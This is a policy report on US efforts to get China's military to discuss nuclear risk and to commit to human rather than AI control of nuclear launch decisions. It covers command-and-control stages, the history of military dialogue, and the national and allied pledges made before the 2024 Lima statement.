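# US–China talks on AI in nuclear command and control, and the search for a commitment from the Chinese military

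## Nuclear command, AI and the Chinese general staff

For about two decades the United States has tried to discuss nuclear risk with China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). More recently it made a narrower request, asking Beijing to promise that humans, not artificial intelligence, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The PLA refused to discuss the topic and Chinese officials declined to make the promise, until President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in Lima, Peru, in November 2024.

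The long wait is puzzling, because the promise looks easy to make. No leader has an obvious reason to want software that can start a nuclear war without him, and a leadership that guards its weapons as closely as China's has less reason than most. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observed that governments in general have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches by itself, but have made no formal commitment to do without one. (The Lima sentence is a political statement, not a treaty.) The steps between the first radar echo and the launch of a missile, and the people involved in each capital, explain some of the difficulty.

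### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on the order. Specialists use the abbreviation NC3 when they include communications in the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much less is publicly known about China's system. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that Beijing publishes guiding principles but few operational details, so the paper's account of the Chinese system relies mostly on secondary sources from inside and outside China.

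In both countries the work runs through roughly the same six steps.

1. Sensing. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches. The Pentagon credits China with about five early-warning satellites as of early 2025, and analysts believe that it is also developing over-the-horizon radars. AI could pick a faint missile track out of far more data than human operators can watch.
2. Assessment. Officers judge whether the signal is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading. AI could merge the feeds from many sensors and estimate how likely each explanation is.
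3. Advice. Commanders and officials brief the leader on what can be done. After a warning, the US president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and military advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). AI could draft the options, rank them and predict the enemy's reply to each.
4. Decision. The US president alone can authorise nuclear use, and his advisers must then pass the order on. In China the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. AI could in principle make this choice itself, or fire automatically once certain conditions hold.
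5. Transmission. The order travels to the forces, with codes that prove it genuine. In China it would most likely go from the Commission straight to the launch units and skip the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. AI could route messages around damaged links and flag forged ones.
6. Launch. Crews check the order, prepare the weapon and fire. AI could guide the weapon or drive the vehicle that carries it. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

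Washington's request concerned the fourth step. But nearly everything a leader knows at that moment has come through the first three, where militaries have the most to gain from faster data processing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a US plan for joint command that follows the sequence "sense, make sense, act". In the paper's account, the plan uses AI mainly in the middle stage and also provides for a connection to nuclear command.

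The extent of AI use in nuclear forces is hard to establish. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports a common assumption that AI has so far been limited to supporting work, such as predicting which parts need maintenance, running training simulators and monitoring forces day to day, and has no role in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. Given the secrecy in all nine nuclear-armed states, this is only a reasonable guess.

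### Two very different forces

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, an annual survey from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). By Kristensen and Korda's figures for January 2026, the United States and Russia together hold about 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads and Russia holds perhaps 4,400, which leaves roughly 3,700 for the United States. That matches the lower end of the range that The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reported from SIPRI's data for the two countries.

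The American stockpile is about six times the size of the Chinese one. The gap is closing, but how fast is disputed. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, though its last three annual reports have left out an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. Kristensen and colleagues cannot reproduce the Pentagon's current count of more than 600 from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to recently built silos. Defence Industry Europe, a trade publication, noted in its summary of SIPRI's findings that 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of today's US stockpile. However, China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and many of these launchers are in the new silos.

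The larger contrast is in readiness. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high-alert missiles, and nearly all of them are American or Russian. China stores the vast majority of its warheads away from the missiles, in regional depots and a central site in the Qinling mountains. Kristensen and Korda think China may have deployed a small number with operational forces, perhaps up to 34.

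Because of this arrangement, a Chinese decision to use nuclear weapons would probably follow a series of smaller decisions. Analysts describe six stages of alert, starting with everyday readiness and then three classes of preparation. In the highest class, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives. The last two stages are a preparatory order, with timing and instructions, and the formal order from the Central Military Commission. In an April 2026 report to the parties of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chinese government described this command as "highly centralized" and said that only the Commission can raise the alert level as well. By contrast, an American president, with missiles already armed and ready, could go from warning to order in a single conference call.

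The two governments also differ in their declared policies on the first use of nuclear weapons. China promises never to use them first under any circumstances. The United States keeps the option of using them first against a broad range of nuclear and non-nuclear threats.

### A false warning and a rushed decision

One of the two main worries about AI in this chain is a false warning that somebody believes. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes a Chinese early-warning system that relies on AI and wrongly reports that US forces have begun a surprise attack, leading China to strike back. If China struck back with nuclear weapons, it would have used them first while believing that it was keeping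 its pledge not to.

Such an error requires both a faulty machine and a person who trusts it. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI (2025) about military AI outside nuclear systems, list the machine's weaknesses as brittleness (a system that works well on familiar inputs can fail badly on unfamiliar ones), hidden bias, and hallucination (the system produces a confident answer without any basis). A large nuclear attack would be a very unfamiliar input, and nobody has recordings of one to train on. The human weakness is usually called automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output over one's own judgement. An officer with a few minutes to decide would struggle to overrule a system that has been right every day for years and cannot explain its output.

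Some Chinese scholars are more optimistic. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that better reconnaissance could calm a crisis between states that distrust each other by giving leaders more credible information about what the other side was doing. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. Saalman reports both arguments. They may well be right about ordinary performance, but the fear is about rare cases, and a system can improve on average while its remaining errors become harder for people to catch.

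The other worry is speed. A missile takes about half an hour to cross between continents, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby, so leaders already have little time to assess an attack, take advice and decide. AI that detects threats and proposes responses faster could give them some more time. It could also leave them with less, if each military comes to expect an answer at the pace of its machines and assumes in its planning that the other side will move as fast. Chen and Zhu saw a version of this danger. If AI helps an enemy find and track mobile missile launchers, the country that owns them has more reason to fire early, before losing them.

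The pressure is greatest under a policy of launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The Pentagon reads China's new silos and early-warning satellites as a move towards such a policy. There is some evidence that the PLA has practised for it. In a November 2021 exercise, a PLA launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of the standard evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues, who recount the episode, add that the Chinese report did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear. They also think the silos and satellites could just as well protect the force in a crisis, without any formal change of policy.

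China usually stores its warheads separately from its missiles, so few missiles would be ready to launch in response to a false alarm outside a crisis. In a serious crisis, China would have raised its alert level and mounted the warheads, and officers would be most inclined to believe a warning. Both dangers would exist even if no machine had the authority to launch.

### Who is who in Washington and Beijing

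The institutions on the two sides look like counterparts and often are not.

| Role | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Orders nuclear use | The president, alone | The Central Military Commission, under its chairman, Xi Jinping |
| Settles the position before talks | The National Security Council at the White House | The Communist Party leadership |
| Conducts diplomacy | The State Department | The Foreign Ministry |
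| Meets foreign defence officials | The Pentagon, which also runs the armed forces | The Defence Ministry, which commands no troops |
| Plans operations and advises the commander | The Joint Chiefs of Staff | The Joint Staff Department |
| Keeps the land-based nuclear missiles | The Air Force | The Rocket Force |

On the American side, everyone in the table answers to the president. The National Security Council brings together the president and the department heads, and its staff prepares what he takes to a summit. The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The Joint Chiefs are the senior officers of the armed services. Their chairman advises the president but commands no forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress that year that he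 belonged to the "chain of communication" for nuclear orders.

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state. Xi heads both, as the Party's general secretary and the country's president, but the lines of authority below him are separate. The Foreign Ministry is part of the government, so, as CSIS's Allen pointed out, it cannot easily speak for the military the way the State Department can speak for the United States. The Defence Ministry does only a small part of the Pentagon's job, chiefly handling contact with foreign militaries and making public statements. A US secretary of defense who wants to meet someone with authority over Chinese forces has to seek out a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission.

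The Rocket Force, which was called the Second Artillery until the end of 2015, runs six bases for missile operations and a seventh that manages the central stock of warheads. In July 2023, Xi replaced its commander and political commissar, who had been removed in an anti-corruption investigation, with officers from the navy and the air force. Kristensen and colleagues think these purges make it unlikely that the leadership would hand warheads to the military in normal times.

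Until January 2016, the Chinese general staff was the General Staff Department, one of four large departments that ran the PLA under the Central Military Commission. It planned operations, gathered intelligence and served as the headquarters of the ground forces, and one of its deputy chiefs usually led the Chinese delegation in the regular talks with the Pentagon. Xi then replaced the four departments with fifteen smaller bodies that report directly to the Commission. One of these, the Joint Staff Department, is now the general staff. It still plans operations for the whole PLA, but the ground forces have their own headquarters. Much of the work of dealing with foreign militaries went to another of the fifteen, the Office for International Military Cooperation, so the officers who plan for war and those who arrange meetings with the Americans now mostly work in different organisations.

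## Washington's attempts to discuss nuclear risk with the Chinese military

Military-to-military dialogue is official contact between the Pentagon or the US armed forces and the PLA. It includes visits by ministers and generals, regular policy talks, phone calls between commanders, and meetings between naval officers about safety at sea. Diplomats handle arms control talks.

For about a decade, Chinese missile officers attended unofficial meetings about nuclear weapons, while the PLA turned down nearly every American proposal to discuss the subject in formal government talks, known as "Track 1". The unofficial meetings were "Track 1.5", where officials and serving officers join academics and researchers in a private capacity. Meetings of academics and researchers alone are called "Track 2".

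### The invitation to General Jing

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed at a 1997 summit to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was then reluctant to hold it, according to Roberts (2020) in *Taking Stock*, a collection of papers by American and Chinese veterans of the unofficial meetings. In China the next year, Clinton announced that neither country would target its strategic nuclear weapons at the other. Kan (2014), in the Congressional Research Service history *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, calls this statement symbolic because nothing was done to implement it. Washington itself ended exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories in 1998, amid allegations of Chinese spying.

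The more persistent effort began under George W. Bush. His defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, complained that China's military was opaque and said he wanted each side to "demystify" itself to the other. In October 2005, Rumsfeld became the first foreigner to visit the headquarters of the Second Artillery, now called the Rocket Force. Its commander, General Jing Zhiyuan, assured him that China would not use nuclear weapons first.

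Washington wanted Jing to visit Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, in return, and to begin a regular dialogue with his American counterpart. Bush discussed an invitation with Hu Jintao, then China's leader, when he received Hu in April 2006. Two months later, Assistant Secretary of Defense Peter Rodman raised it in Beijing at the Defense Consultative Talks, the main regular meeting between the Pentagon and the PLA. Jing declined to schedule a visit. In June 2007, another Pentagon official, Richard Lawless, told the House Armed Services Committee that the PLA would not set a date for any dialogue on nuclear policy, strategy and doctrine.

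It is not entirely clear what Hu had agreed to. Roberts, who later ran nuclear policy at the Pentagon, writes that the summit produced an agreement to start an official nuclear dialogue. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, describe a presidential commitment that was never honoured. But Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who contributed a chapter to Roberts's collection, mentions only a suggestion from Bush. If Hu made a promise, his own missile commander ignored it, and Kan reports that the refusal raised questions about Hu's control over the PLA. The refusal is much easier to explain if Hu only listened politely to Bush's suggestion.

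Jing was not avoiding Americans altogether. In August 2007 he received the chairman of that same House committee, Ike Skelton, at his headquarters.

### One official meeting, and several refusals

The PLA then made some concessions. In December 2007 its delegation to the Defense Consultative Talks included the Second Artillery's deputy chief of staff, Yang Zhiguo. In April 2008 the two defence ministries met at the Pentagon to discuss nuclear strategy. They called it a meeting of experts, which kept it at a low level. Yao describes it as partly a response to repeated American requests and says the two sides agreed to meet again.

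The US and Chinese militaries did not hold a second session of nuclear talks after their 2008 meeting. In October 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of a large arms sale to Taiwan, and the PLA responded by suspending military exchanges, including the second session. Exchanges resumed the following year without the nuclear talks. The Pentagon told Congress in August 2010 that the PLA had not agreed to another round, and Yao wrote a decade later that the 2008 meeting had happened only once. The PLA was not opposed to discussing nuclear policy in every form, since at one stage it proposed turning the annual defence policy talks into a "Strategic Dialogue" that would include the subject.

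Barack Obama's administration tried several approaches.

- In October 2009 Robert Gates, who served both Bush and Obama as defense secretary, raised the lack of nuclear talks with General Xu Caihou, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Xu did pay a short visit to Strategic Command on that trip. So an officer who outranked Jing went where Jing would not, and the talks still did not follow.
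- Washington gave Beijing a chance to comment while it was preparing its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out American nuclear policy. Beijing did not take it. When the review was finished, the administration offered a detailed briefing, but only through official channels, hoping that this would bring the Chinese to the table. They declined. Santoro and Gromoll suppose that they were confident of getting the information elsewhere, which seems right, as the briefing concerned the unclassified version.
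- In January 2011 Gates went to Beijing, seven months after the PLA had refused to host him. He proposed a strategic dialogue and invited Jing once more. The PLA agreed to "study" the idea. It also issued a press statement summing up his visit before he had met Jing.

The joint statement that Obama and Hu issued on 19 January 2011 did not mention a strategic dialogue. In April, a PLA spokesman would not acknowledge that the proposal was under consideration.

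In May 2011, the United States and China began the Strategic Security Dialogue, which brought PLA officers and Foreign Ministry officials together with their American counterparts. The Pentagon presented it as the result of Gates's proposal, but this overstated the connection, because the first session discussed cyber operations and maritime disputes. A working group on cyber security followed, and met in July and December 2013. By early 2014 the Pentagon had briefed the PLA on its doctrine for cyber operations, hoping for a similar briefing in return, but did not receive one. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA hackers, and China suspended the working group.

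### The dialogue that officials attended in private

Americans and Chinese discussed nuclear weapons in great detail once or twice a year in a Track 1.5 dialogue, which began in 2004 and had met 22 times by 2019, nearly always in Beijing or Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on weapons of mass destruction, spent about $5 million on it, or some $230,000 a meeting. Research institutes organised the sessions, and the Chinese institutes had ties to the PLA and the Foreign Ministry.

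Chinese participants came to the early meetings with prepared talking points, and the two sides took four or five years to agree on what basic words meant. The Chinese associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they were alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. Americans used "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons first or to start an arms race. The Chinese thought the term referred to the whole balance of power, and wondered whether it meant holding China down.

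Second Artillery officers did not attend the talks at first. From the late 2000s they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table, and some presented papers. Attendance at the Beijing round grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80, including serving generals and weapons scientists. Yao particularly remembers an American presentation on how Washington and Moscow verified their arms reductions, and one by Hu Side, China's leading nuclear scientist, on the modernisation of the Chinese arsenal. The talks also covered missile defence, the safety of nuclear materials, North Korea, crisis management and eventually AI.

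Washington's main purpose in the unofficial talks was to prepare for official ones. The best chance came in June 2013, when Obama and Xi held a friendly summit at Sunnylands in California. Afterwards, many Chinese participants in the unofficial talks told the Americans that they would recommend moving to official (Track 1) talks, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. Beijing still refused. It had said for years that it would talk when conditions were ripe, without saying what those conditions were. After repeated American requests, it also argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well.

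This put the American sponsors in an awkward position, because every good unofficial meeting weakened their case for an official one. They warned repeatedly that they might stop paying. The PLA side had postponed the 2018 Beijing round, which Yao attributes to new US sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its head. No Rocket Force officers attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii, their first absence in several years. (Santoro and Gromoll date that meeting to May, Yao to June.) Chinese participants had also begun to have trouble with visas and at American airports. The sponsors gave their partners until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing round. When no date was set, they stopped paying and formally ended the series.

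Santoro and Gromoll judge that both countries gained from the dialogue, China because it received a lot of information and the United States because the information it received was rare. A favourable verdict was to be expected, since both were regular participants, Santoro helped to organise the meetings, and the agency that funded the dialogue also funded their review. But they acknowledge that it failed in its main purpose. By the mid-2010s the Americans had persuaded several Chinese participants, who openly favoured official talks. Those participants did not make the decision, however, and one of them said that Beijing "was not listening to us".

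Some discussion continued without officials. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that a Track 2 meeting in Shanghai after the pandemic again covered nuclear weapons and posture in detail.

### Telephones

Washington could wait another year to discuss nuclear strategy, but it had a simpler and more urgent request: a Chinese officer who would answer the phone if ships or aircraft collided.

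Admiral Joseph Prueher commanded American forces in the Pacific during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles into waters near the island. A Chinese naval officer later asked him what he had been thinking during the crisis. "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," he replied. Prueher was ambassador in Beijing by April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The damaged plane landed on Hainan Island, and the PLA detained its crew of 24 for 11 days. Prueher now had phone numbers for Chinese officials, but in the first hours neither the Foreign Ministry nor the PLA would answer or return his calls. Kan lists the existing hotline between the two presidents among the arrangements whose limits the crisis exposed.

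The Pentagon formally proposed its own hotline with the PLA in February 2004. The PLA gave no encouraging answer until June 2007, agreed in principle that November and signed an agreement in February 2008. Three months later, Admiral Timothy Keating, the US Pacific commander, made the first operational call, to a deputy chief of the Chinese general staff, to arrange for two American transport planes to deliver relief supplies after the Sichuan earthquake.

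In March 2009 Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in the Yellow Sea and the South China Sea. The telephone link seemed made for such incidents, but Gates told reporters that he had not used it. The chief of the Chinese general staff did not promise that the PLA would use the link until May 2011. From 2013 the Obama administration treated it as an ordinary telephone, and the two countries' top officers and defence ministers began to hold routine calls. This was probably the most sensible use of the link, because an officer who is used to routine calls from an American counterpart may be more likely to answer in a crisis. But American commanders had placed much the same hope in personal acquaintance before 2001.

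The two militaries also had a maritime agreement, signed in January 1998, which provided for meetings about safety at sea and in the air. It contained no rules for encounters or procedure for a crisis. The first joint exercise under it, a search-and-rescue drill, took place after eight years of talks. At a session in Honolulu in October 2010, the PLA delegation rejected the idea of an accident. It argued that American reconnaissance caused the danger, so any new collision would be America's fault. Kan sets out the pessimistic reading, that the two sides understood each other and wanted different things. In this reading, China wanted the reconnaissance flights to stop, and a safety procedure would have made them easier to continue.

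### Cancelled and restored

In 2017 the two countries created the Joint Staff Dialogue Mechanism to connect the PLA's new Joint Staff Department with the American Joint Chiefs. In principle, this gave Washington the standing link it had wanted to the officers who plan operations.

In August 2022 China cancelled several military channels in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Early in 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States until an American fighter shot it down, and the Pentagon's Chinese counterparts did not answer its calls. Military telephone contact did not help when it was most needed in the bilateral crises of 2001, 2009 and 2023. Nobody in Beijing answered in two of them, and Washington did not use the line in the other.

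In a speech later in 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out a modest agenda for nuclear talks. He wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to notify one another before they tested ballistic missiles. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald noted that Russia already had such agreements with the United States and China, but that the United States and China had none with each other. China's agreement with Russia dates from 2009, so the PLA evidently had no objection in principle to announcing a launch.

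Relations improved in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in California. Earlier that month, officials from the two governments had held talks on arms control and nonproliferation. The Americans made three proposals:

1. notification of missile launches;
2. a crisis hotline;
3. measures to avoid collisions and misunderstandings between satellites in space.

None of these would have limited China's warheads. The third was also an old request. In October 2006 the head of Strategic Command said he wanted to discuss with the PLA how to handle collisions and interference between satellites, so that neither side would mistake an accident for an attack. Three months later the PLA destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test.

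Military contacts resumed soon after the summit. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs and the chief of China's Joint Staff Department spoke in late 2023, and defence officials held policy talks in January 2024. According to Reuters' *China, Russia should clarify nuclear weapons are not controlled by AI* (2024), the two sides resumed discussing nuclear weapons that January as part of the return to normal military communications, though nobody expected formal negotiations soon. On 31 May the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, met his new Chinese counterpart, Admiral Dong Jun, in Singapore. American officials confirmed that nuclear concerns were on the agenda.

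Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators on 15 May 2024 that China had not responded substantively to the three proposals and had declined a second meeting (Liang and Kuramitsu, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, 2024). In June, Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said this was because China was reluctant to have any discussion implying that it might limit the growth of its arsenal (The Washington Times, 2024). He thought China might discuss other nuclear matters, including AI.

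China had also made a proposal that went unanswered. In February 2024 it urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty among themselves. When a senator asked about a specific Chinese proposal on no first use, Jenkins said that she knew of it but that American agencies would have to consider it together. She also questioned how such a policy fitted with China's build-up. Washington was asking for practical steps that left policy unchanged, while Beijing was asking for a change of policy, so each could say that the other would not engage.

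In July 2024 China suspended the diplomats' arms control talks. These had already stopped in practice, because China had refused since at least the spring to schedule a second session. Military channels stayed open, and in August Sullivan went to Beijing and met General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that would give a nuclear order.

The change of administration in Washington did not revive the three proposals. In October 2025, shortly before a meeting with Xi, President Donald Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) wrote in its winter bulletin that the two countries had neither an arms control agreement nor risk-reduction measures. This is slightly overstated, since they have a defence telephone link and rules for encounters at sea, but it is fair for nuclear forces. In September 2026 the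 two governments announced a separate channel for AI incidents.

### What the PLA would discuss

The channels differed greatly in how long they lasted.

| Channel | Period | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Consultative Talks | From 1997 | 15 rounds by 2014, with several years missed |
| Maritime safety meetings | From 1998 | Irregular; none in 2007 |
| Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue | 2004–2019 | 22 meetings; the US sponsor ended it |
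| Official talks on nuclear strategy | April 2008 | One meeting |
| Defence telephone link | From 2008 | Used for disaster relief and, from 2013, routine calls |
| Cyber working group | July 2013 to May 2014 | Two meetings |
| Diplomats' arms control talks | November 2023 to July 2024 | One meeting |

The official channels that lasted had broad agendas, and either side could attend without conceding anything. The two official meetings devoted to nuclear weapons or arms control were held fifteen years apart, and neither led to a follow-up meeting.

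The PLA did discuss other topics, including disaster relief, search and rescue, and conduct at sea. In April 2014 its navy joined others in approving a code for unplanned encounters between ships, which it had blocked in 2012. In 2013 Xi suggested to Obama that the two militaries notify each other of major activities and agree on rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft. The PLA also helped to search for Americans missing from the Korean War. Washington first pressed the matter in 1992, but the PLA did not agree to open its archives until 2008. Its own researchers did the searching, and the Pentagon paid up to $150,000 a year for the work. The 16-year wait for access to records half a century old suggests that some of the delay on nuclear talks was simply the PLA's normal pace.

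Disputes over Taiwan caused many of the interruptions. China suspended military contacts in 2008 and 2010 after American arms sales to Taiwan, postponed visits and exercises after another sale in 2011, and cancelled meetings in 2022 after Pelosi's visit. Contacts usually resumed. The PLA hosted the Defense Consultative Talks in December 2011, less than three months after that year's sale. But China refused to discuss nuclear weapons even when other military contacts were under way. Jing declined his invitation while military ties were warming, in the same year that the PLA's highest-ranking officer visited the United States. In the spring of 2024, defence officials were talking again, but China still would not schedule another session on arms control.

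## Promises each side made alone before the leaders' statement

While official talks were stalled, each government published promises of its own without asking for anything in exchange. By the time Biden and Xi met in Lima, the United States had pledged in writing to keep people in its nuclear decisions. China had a sixty-year-old policy of not using nuclear weapons first and some newer principles on military AI.

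### What a promise costs

Governments can commit themselves in several ways, which run roughly from cheap to expensive.

1. A unilateral declaration. One government announces what it will or will not do. The announcement costs little to make and, apart from some embarrassment, little to abandon. A rival can rely on it only if the author seems to have its own reasons for keeping it.
2. Parallel declarations. Rivals make similar promises separately. India's foreign secretary announced in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", and Pakistan has told the United Nations that it supports the same principle. Both appear in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a list of national pledges. Each government still picks its own words and can drop them without consulting the other, though doing so would give the other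 an excuse to follow.
3. A joint political statement. Leaders agree on one text, which takes bargaining, and a leader who breaks it breaks his word to particular people. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France affirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and that nobody must fight one. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, amid nuclear threats. The other signatories could quote Russia's own words back at it, but that was about all.
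4. A confidence-building measure. This is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that such measures are non-binding, so a state can stop at any time. But it has to give up some information each time it complies, and its rival can see whether it has. In September 2024 China notified several countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, according to an official Chinese account reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).
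5. A treaty with verification. The parties accept legal limits and let each other check them, which can mean admitting foreign inspectors to missile bases. A rival can then rely on what its own inspectors see. In the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state under Biden, warned that Washington would be less confident in its judgements of Russian compliance without the procedures of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals. No treaty covers AI in nuclear command. An international commission on military AI has called for one, as UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, noted.

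A government's behaviour can give a unilateral declaration more weight than the words alone. China keeps most of its warheads away from its missiles, which would make a surprise first strike hard to carry out and gives its no-first-use policy some credibility. This did not persuade the U.S. Department of Defense, which wrote in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* that it expected China's larger arsenal to give its leaders more options, including "limited nuclear first use". A promise about software is even harder to back up with behaviour, because satellites cannot photograph software.

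### One sentence in the posture review

In the same review, the Pentagon made the main American pledge, promising that in every case a human would stay "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

On paper, Washington promised to keep people involved well before and well after the president's decision, because the pledge covers both "informing" and "executing" it. Informing includes sensing, assessment and advice, and executing includes transmission and launch. Washington took for granted that the president makes the decision.

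The Pentagon did not define "critical", so the scope of its promise is unclear. If software discards a thousand faint radar tracks and shows an officer the three that remain, the officer is clearly in the loop for those three, but discarding the others may or may not have been a critical action. The problem extends beyond the United States. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found that states had yet to define clearly which actions must remain under human oversight.

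The sentence also does not mention AI, and would apply equally to a crude automatic trigger built from 1960s electronics. The Pentagon included the pledge to show that the United States handles its nuclear weapons carefully. It closes a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launch, in which the Pentagon also explained that its land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that, in the most plausible scenarios, the president would have time to deliberate.

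The promise takes up only a sentence or two of the document, which is mainly about deterrence. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2022 that the Pentagon published the document in one volume with the national defence strategy and a review of missile defence. In it, the Pentagon called China the "overall pacing challenge" for American defence planning and listed the weapons meant to dissuade Beijing from even limited nuclear use, including a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles. The Pentagon also considered adopting a no-first-use policy but rejected the idea as an unacceptable risk.

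He would also have noticed that the pledge was not addressed to him. No other government signed the review, and nothing in it obliges the United States to warn anyone before changing the policy. Administrations routinely replace these documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023), the new review replaced the 2018 guidance and cancelled a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile that the Navy had begun studying in 2019. Because the pledge is a single sentence, a later administration could remove it much more easily than Biden's cancelled the missile.

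### Britain and France

Britain published a pledge first, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022. It promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The pledge mentions AI explicitly but allows extensive use of it. It establishes who is in charge without specifying what a person must do.

In late July France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, to a conference of the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it they promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The pledge is seventh in a list of nine measures to reduce risk, and the three governments described it as consistent with their long-standing policy. The Pentagon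 used nearly the same wording in October.

The three governments that wrote this text are allies, and none of them was promising anything to a rival, so from China's perspective it was still a unilateral declaration. The paper also condemned Russia's "reckless nuclear actions", which likely made it less attractive to Moscow. France cited the pledge again in its report to the treaty's 2026 conference.

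The pledge has probably not constrained the Pentagon much so far. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp reported that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses, though some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyber attack. Still, a government can more easily make such a promise before it has a system to give up.

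### The clause Washington took out

On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States announced a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding list of good practices that other states could endorse. Washington deliberately chose a non-binding form. It opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and preferred statements about how existing law applied to them, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). A clear majority of states in the international talks on such weapons wanted a binding agreement.

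The February version of the declaration contained a clause on nuclear weapons, taken from the three allies' pledge. Any nuclear-armed state that endorsed the declaration would also have endorsed the principle in that clause. The revised version that Washington issued in November omitted it.

Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department explained the change at the United Nations on 13 November. She said many governments had welcomed the assurance, but consultations had shown that the connection between AI and nuclear weapons "requires much more discussion". The United States had removed the clause so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for states that might otherwise endorse the text.

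Jenkins did not identify the objectors. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* assumes that China was one of them and infers that there were others. That is plausible, given Beijing's caution in its direct contacts with Washington, but her remarks do not confirm it. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so few governments could have been worried about their own command systems. Some may have disliked endorsing a sentence that treated nuclear use as an ordinary sovereign decision.

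By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed the declaration, and more joined within days, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The final text covers legal compliance, testing, safeguards, bias and staff training, according to AGORA's summary, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). Nobody can tell how many of those states would have declined to endorse it if the nuclear clause had remained.

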